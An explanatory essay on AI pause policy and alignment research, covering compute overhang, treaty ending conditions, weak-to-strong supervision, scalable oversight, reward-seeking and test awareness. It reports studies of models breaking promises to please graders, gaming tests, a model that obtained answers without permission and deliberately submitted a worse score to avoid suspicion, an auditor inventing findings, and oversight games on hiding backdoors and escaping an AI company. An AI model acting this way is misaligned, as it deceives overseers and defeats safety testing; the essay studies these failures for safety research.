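There is no good way now to settle how much time alignment would need. Nobody knows how much work remains, and the field has no agreed measure of progress, whereas forecasters of AI capabilities can at least check their models against past progress. Any figure for the time needed, from Amodei's one or two years to MIRI's decades, is therefore a judgement about how hard the problem is. Most of the measures that companies have adopted would be too short by any of these estimates.

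### What piles up during a pause

A pause can make later progress faster. If companies keep buying chips and developing ideas while they are not allowed to build stronger models, they can use them all as soon as the pause ends. This is called the overhang objection. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the researcher Tom Davidson applies it to Plan A, in which governments hold back better algorithms from about 2030 while the number of chips keeps growing.

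The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Davidson uses this estimate to work out what would happen if the deal failed:

| Year the deal fails | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Length, if it would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times as fast | About 2 weeks |
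| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times as fast | Less than a day |

The figures for 2040 extend a rough rule very far, and something other than chips might slow the explosion. But even going by the figures for 2033, people would have almost no time to react. Companies would also have a stock of published algorithms that governments had banned as too dangerous, and a cheater could use them all at once. By then, many more companies and countries would have enough chips to try.

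How much harm a failed deal would do depends on how high the risk would have been without one. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster adds little risk. But if the risk was only 10% because a shortage of chips would have kept progress slow, a failed deal could make things much worse.

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with this problem. America would put its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running. If either country broke the deal, the other would destroy its data centres, so the stored-up compute would be gone before anyone could use it.

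Davidson doubts this would work. Inspectors might take days to notice a violation, and by then the cheater could have copied its new model elsewhere. The other country would also have to carry out its threat. It would lose its own data centres in return and still be behind, because the cheater would keep what it had learned. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which works when both sides decide not to attack, this arrangement works only if one side does attack. Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could make that decision automatically, but countries would then have to trust AI to bomb data centres.

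Davidson would rather stop building chips and factories, and then let capabilities grow slowly through better software. Governments could add chips later, but they would find it very hard to destroy valuable ones they already had. A contributor to Plan A favours a similar approach and guesses that heavily restricting the supply of compute might by itself buy 15 to 30 years.

This approach has drawbacks too. Davidson concedes that adding chips is probably a safer way to make AI more capable, because large models can reason in text that people can read, while more efficient designs might reason in a form that nobody can follow. Better software is also easier to steal than a data centre, so it would help secret projects more. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer but would start with the one that is easier to reverse.

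The overhang objection is weaker against a halt like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, which restricts both chips and research. It is strongest against a pause that stops only the training of new models. Gan's response window shrinks for the same reason.

### Who decides that it is over

If a pause is to last until AI is safe, someone has to decide when AI is safe enough to end it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer, and found that none sets a test for when its purpose has been achieved. Their terms for ending mostly cover how a country can leave early. An AI agreement would need a test, because its members want the benefits of advanced AI eventually.

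Finke assumes an agreement between China and the NATO countries that limits the compute used in training and raises the limit in steps. Finke grades the main possible conditions for raising the limit by whether they track the real danger, are easy to verify, leave countries some freedom and have worked in earlier treaties.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves countries free | Precedent |
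|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Only the last condition measures whether the pause has achieved its purpose, and it is the hardest to define. MIRI's draft would require, among other things, an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. A council of experts could decide whether that consensus exists, but governments might disagree with its members about how much risk is acceptable or which risks matter. Companies would also work hard to pass any test, whether or not their systems were safe.

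The council could instead set specific problems, such as proving mathematically that a system obeys certain safety rules, or building a capable model that nobody can trick into producing harmful output. Finke describes a case that shows why the second result is hard to trust. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to break a system's safeguards, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

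A record without accidents would be even weaker evidence. Weak systems might cause no serious harm for years because they are weak, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose.

Finke recommends postponing the decision on how the slowdown would end. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the members would have to accept them. If the members could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could also withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months because the fastest builders have needed about that long to complete a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began one.

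This would give the experts time to learn what a good test looks like. But an extension requires agreement, so a country that wanted to resume could refuse and wait for the deadline. The limit would then end even if the research had shown that the danger had not decreased. If the agreement instead continued until everyone accepted the test, one cautious government could keep it in force indefinitely.

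Whoever decides would also have to rely on evidence from the systems the agreement allows, since nobody could first build a superintelligence to test the alignment methods on.

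## Whether safety results from weak systems hold for stronger ones

If researchers developed a method that made weak models behave as intended in every test they could think of, they would still need a reason to expect it to work on a much more capable model before relying on it there. That reason could be a trend of the method working on successively stronger models, or an explanation of why it works that holds at any level of capability.

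It is hard to measure whether safety results hold as models get stronger, because someone has to judge whether the stronger model behaved well. If a superintelligence wrote a million lines of complicated code, nobody could reliably tell whether it was safe to run. To work around this, researchers use a weak model to stand in for the human supervisor and a stronger model to stand in for the superintelligence, on tasks where the researchers know the right answers.

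### Weak models as teachers

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a family of models in which the largest had about ten million times the training compute of the smallest. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect teaching. The share of the performance gap recovered is

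(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where "student" is the accuracy of the large model with weak teaching, "supervisor" that of the small model, and "ceiling" that of the large model with perfect teaching. If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered 15 of 30 points, or half the gap. A student that merely copied its supervisor would recover nothing.

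| Task | Share recovered with plain training | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging the tone of a text | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Encouraging the student to trust its own confident answers, which raised the share from about 25% to nearly 80% across the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% across some small gaps | Adding models of intermediate size |
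| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training without labels, which still left a large gap |

The student models almost always outperformed their supervisors, even though the training rewarded them for copying their supervisors' labels. Burns and colleagues think a large model has already learned a lot about a task from its earlier training, so weak labels only have to bring out what it learned.

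Of these tasks, predicting people's preferences is the closest to alignment work, because developers train chatbots to give the answers that such a predictor rates highly. Weak supervision worked worst on this task, even when the gap between the weak and strong models was fairly small.

Making the student larger raised the share recovered on language tasks but lowered it on chess puzzles. Extending the trend from either kind of task would have given the wrong prediction for the other, and nobody knows whether aligning a superintelligence would be more like the language tasks or the chess puzzles.

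Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, which is some of the best evidence that stronger models could be easier to align. But when the gap between student and supervisor was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. On language tasks, stopping training at peak accuracy raised the share recovered by 15 percentage points. Burns and colleagues could find that peak only by using the correct answers, which the supervisors of a superhuman model would not have.

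Later theoretical work suggests the same. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's errors that depend mainly on the supervisor's quality and the training objective. The student also does worse if it trains too long on the supervisor's labels. Under certain assumptions, the student outperforms the supervisor by at least the amount they disagree.

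Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment was easier than the real problem in some ways. The models were trained on a vast amount of human writing, which included examples of people doing these tasks well, whereas nobody has written down examples of superhuman work. A future model will also be very good at predicting human errors, so it could easily learn to give the answer people would give instead of the true one. Nothing in the experiment gave the models a reason to answer wrongly on purpose.

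### Oversight across a wider gap

People can use AI to help them supervise a stronger system. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who worked on difficult questions with an unreliable AI assistant did much better than either the assistant alone or people without help. But the assistant was not deliberately deceptive.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to get past it. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, a chess rating system applied here to which model's answers people prefer. A 400-point gap means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds at that gap.

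| Game | What the overseen side tries to do | Success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide that it is the killer among a group of villagers | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge of the wrong answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Hide a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Escape from an AI company in a role-play | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much less impressive than it looks beside the others, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while players who act at random almost never win the other games. As the gap grows, the chance of success generally falls further, though in debate it settles near 50%.

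These estimates rely on straight lines that Engels and colleagues fitted to the results, and the lines may not hold for stronger models. In the backdoor games, even the strongest attackers succeeded only about half the time against the weakest reviewers. The models were also following an instruction to be deceptive, and a model that learned deception in training may be quite different.

More hopefully, in three of the games (Mafia, debate and the wargame), overseers gained more from general ability than the systems they oversaw. Backdoor code was the exception, but stronger attackers did better there because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better. So developers may be able to choose forms of oversight that favour the overseer.

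They could also divide a wide gap into steps. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next. Every step has to succeed. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer, skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and an overseer catches a system of its own ability 99% of the time. The formula from Engels and colleagues then gives:

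| Number of steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 91% | 83% |
| 5 | 98% | 88% |
| 20 | 99% | 78% |

Using more, smaller steps helps at first because each overseer supervises a system closer to its own ability. After about five steps, the added chances to fail outweigh this benefit. Even the best plan fails 12% of the time, which is far too often if a single failure could be irreversible. If an overseer caught a system of its own ability only half the time, one step would succeed about 1% of the time and two steps would do slightly worse. Small steps therefore work only if oversight is already very good when the overseer and the system are equally capable.

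Training can make a small model better at overseeing other models. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, to find behaviours that researchers had hidden in other models. It scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and its skill carried over to harder cases. In earlier attempts, however, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings because the training rewarded them. Rosu and Wang also cite a test in which the auditing systems that developers use largely failed against models that researchers had trained to resist them.

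### Failures that grow with training

In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model can learn to do what its developers want or whatever it believes the grader rewards, which is called reward-seeking. The two kinds of model look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

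In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run and made two copies of each. Using invented documents, they trained one copy to believe that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other to believe the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

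| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version of the model did what the grader rewarded, and its written reasoning often made this explicit. A model that followed its developers would have done the opposite, because the leadership wanted honesty whenever the grader rewarded finishing.

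The same thing happened with harmless preferences about programming style. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

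This experiment is good evidence that an alignment failure can grow during training, but it was a single run without safety training, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The later versions were also more capable, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of capability from the effect of the training itself.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) made a first attempt to find the effect elsewhere, using the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Perhaps something in OpenAI's training caused it, in which case other developers could avoid it. Or perhaps the effect requires more training or a more capable model, in which case researchers who had only models like Olmo would have missed a failure that a frontier model already had.

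A theory of how training works could help settle whether safety results from weak systems hold for stronger ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL* leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

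Suppose a model's training is split equally among 100 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind can be reinforced in a hundredth of the training. The habit of working out what the grader will reward can help with all of them, so training can reinforce it a hundred times as often. In the toy model, reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough.

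Developers make models more general partly by training them on many kinds of task, so if the hypothesis is right, progress in capabilities tends to make this failure more likely. But researchers could test the prediction by varying the training of small models. If it held there and then in a frontier model, they would have the start of an explanation rather than just a trend.

The same trait can also become more dangerous without becoming more common. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that reward-seeking systems are at first easier to defend against than an AI with a hidden long-term plan, because each copy cares only about its own reward and modest payments would satisfy many of them. Once they far exceed human ability, however, they pose an enormous risk of loss of control. Even the claim that they are easier to defend against at first may be too optimistic, since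 Amodei describes the agents in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident as sacrificing themselves for the success of the group.

### When a model recognises the test

A safety test is much less informative if the model identifies what the testers want. OpenAI researchers call it "metagaming" when a model reasons about feedback or oversight outside the situation it has been given. A model can do this without deciding whether it is being tested, trained or deployed.

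On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of their transcripts. They acted to please a grader in 39% to 42%, so they sometimes did this without writing about it. In one transcript, a model gave the right answer by following the user's preference, but it did so because it expected graders to reward that, which is the motive the test was meant to expose.

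Newer models show similar behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a companion post by Højmark and colleagues, cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The post also describes a version of Claude Mythos that obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

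These figures come from different models and methods, so they do not establish a trend. But Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because developers keep using more reinforcement learning and models are becoming more aware of their situation.

If they are right, tests may become less reliable when people need them most. A model that seeks reward can score very well on alignment tests, and training it against bad behaviour may only teach it what the grader punishes and in which situations. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that they had found behaviour consistent with scheming, or pretending to be aligned, across frontier models, and had a method that reduced it. But Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware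 of its graders.

### Alignment that spreads

Good behaviour can also spread beyond the training tasks. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and accepting correction in realistic situations from health, science and education. The models improved broadly across several tests of alignment.

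Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models and their own training data. They reproduced the main results with one model, GPT-OSS-20B, which also held up better when users asked it to play a harmful character. The results were much weaker with two other models. They suspect that their data was not good enough to improve those models, and that newer models had less room for improvement.

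If the first explanation is right and better models need better examples of good behaviour, data that works on weak models during a pause could be useless for strong ones, and people might eventually be unable to produce good enough examples. The second explanation is more encouraging, since it would mean the newer models already behaved fairly well.

Both experiments test whether good behaviour carries over from one subject to another, and neither compares a weak model with a much stronger one. Transfer between subjects is easier to test and may be a different problem. A reward-seeking model would also score highly if it recognised the tests.

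Nobody can yet predict in general what a model will pursue in unfamiliar conditions. Brown and Young (2026) began the work in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* because the field lacked a principled understanding of this question. They trained systems on more than 100 different training sequences and observed them in over 250 new environments. Conspicuous features of the environment strongly influenced what the systems pursued.

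### What Amodei and Yudkowsky would expect

Amodei justified waiting until now by arguing that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, so people could not have studied these failures in them. The experiments on reward-seeking largely support this. A halt in 2023 would have left researchers without o3, and without any model that hides a suspiciously good score. But Burns and colleagues learned something lasting about supervision with the models of 2023, so those models were more useful for safety research than Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests.

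Yudkowsky's argument implies that the same pattern will continue, and that the worst failures may first appear in a system that can act on them. A model cannot seriously consider overpowering its developers until it has a real chance of succeeding. In 2022 he guessed that if deception appears at a typical point in the sequence of problems, about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems will appear after it. He made clear that this was only a guess, but deception has since appeared, and nobody has a list of the problems that will follow.

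He also expects fixes to fail together after a rapid gain in capability, and uses human evolution as his example. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and for most of human history people's desires served that end well enough. Then technology advanced quickly and people invented contraception, which let them satisfy those desires without having children. This is only one case, and in AI training, unlike evolution, developers can watch what a model does and correct it along the way, though how much that helps depends on whether the model hides what it is doing.

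Researchers can try to produce dangerous failures early in a weaker model instead of waiting for them to occur naturally, as Redwood Research did when it trained models to cheat on their tests. One of these models, based on gpt-oss-120b, became more than twice as sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Yudkowsky accepts that this approach could help if researchers foresee all the important failures, manage to produce them, and find solutions that still work in the real case, but he doubts they can do all of that.

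Højmark and colleagues suggest using invented documents to give models false beliefs, in order to study other tendencies that a model might hide when it suspects a test. For example, researchers might convince a weak model that nobody is monitoring it and see what it does. However, a more capable model might recognize the deception, and a weak model that believes it could escape may still behave differently from a strong model that could.

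The two views predict similar results at first. If Amodei is right, methods from this year's models will mostly keep working on next year's, and new failures will appear in mild forms first. If Yudkowsky is right, many methods will also keep working while models are at safe levels, but then several will fail at once. A run of successes on safe models is therefore only weak evidence against Yudkowsky. Repeated failures would be stronger evidence against Amodei, because they would mean that even small increases in capability stop the methods from working.

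In a more useful experiment, one team would study small models and write down which problems a larger model will have and which fixes will work, before another team tests the larger model. If these predictions kept coming true across several generations, including predictions of failures that no smaller model had shown, they would weaken Yudkowsky's claim that the important surprises come late. Repeated failures that nobody had predicted would make safety work on weak systems look much less valuable.

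### Climbing in small steps

A middle position is to study the strongest system that is still safe, solve the problems that appear, and then build a slightly stronger one. Biologists did something similar when they relaxed the Asilomar rules in stages, and the governments in Plan A would too.

If this position is right, a method should carry over well across a small gap between models and badly across a large one. Burns and colleagues tested this by using each model to teach a slightly larger one, with two intermediate sizes between the first supervisor and the final student. On chess puzzles, this worked much better than having the first supervisor teach the final student directly. In early experiments on language tasks, it helped only slightly, and it didn't help at all in predicting people's preferences. Intermediate steps therefore help when the size of the gap causes the trouble, but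 not when a method already works badly across a small gap.

Developers would also have to make each model only slightly more capable than the last. If AI does most of the research, the gap could be large even under a limit on compute. Researchers would also need time to study each new model before anyone used it to build the next. The waiting period Amodei proposes would give them two or three months.

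The risk also accumulates. Engels and colleagues give a formula for repeated rounds of oversight in which any failure means permanent loss of control. If each round has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of still being in control falls to half after 69 rounds. At 10%, it takes seven. Taking larger steps would reduce the number of rounds but make each one more dangerous.

Moving in small steps also departs from the original proposal, because developers would keep building stronger systems before anyone had solved alignment. They would need to know how close they were to the dangerous level, and uncertainty about such a threshold made cooperation collapse in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment.

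If a halt began now, researchers could still test, to some extent, whether safety results hold for stronger models. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, so researchers could develop a method on small models and try it on progressively stronger ones, up to the best of late 2026. They could do this many times without pressure from new frontier models or rivals. A halt in 2023 would have limited these tests to models no stronger than GPT-4.

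But the series has to end before the systems are strong enough that a failure could be catastrophic. For stronger systems, people would have to rely on an explanation of why the method works, such as LawZero's proof for an AI that only makes predictions. Researchers can test the proof's assumptions only on systems that are safe to build.
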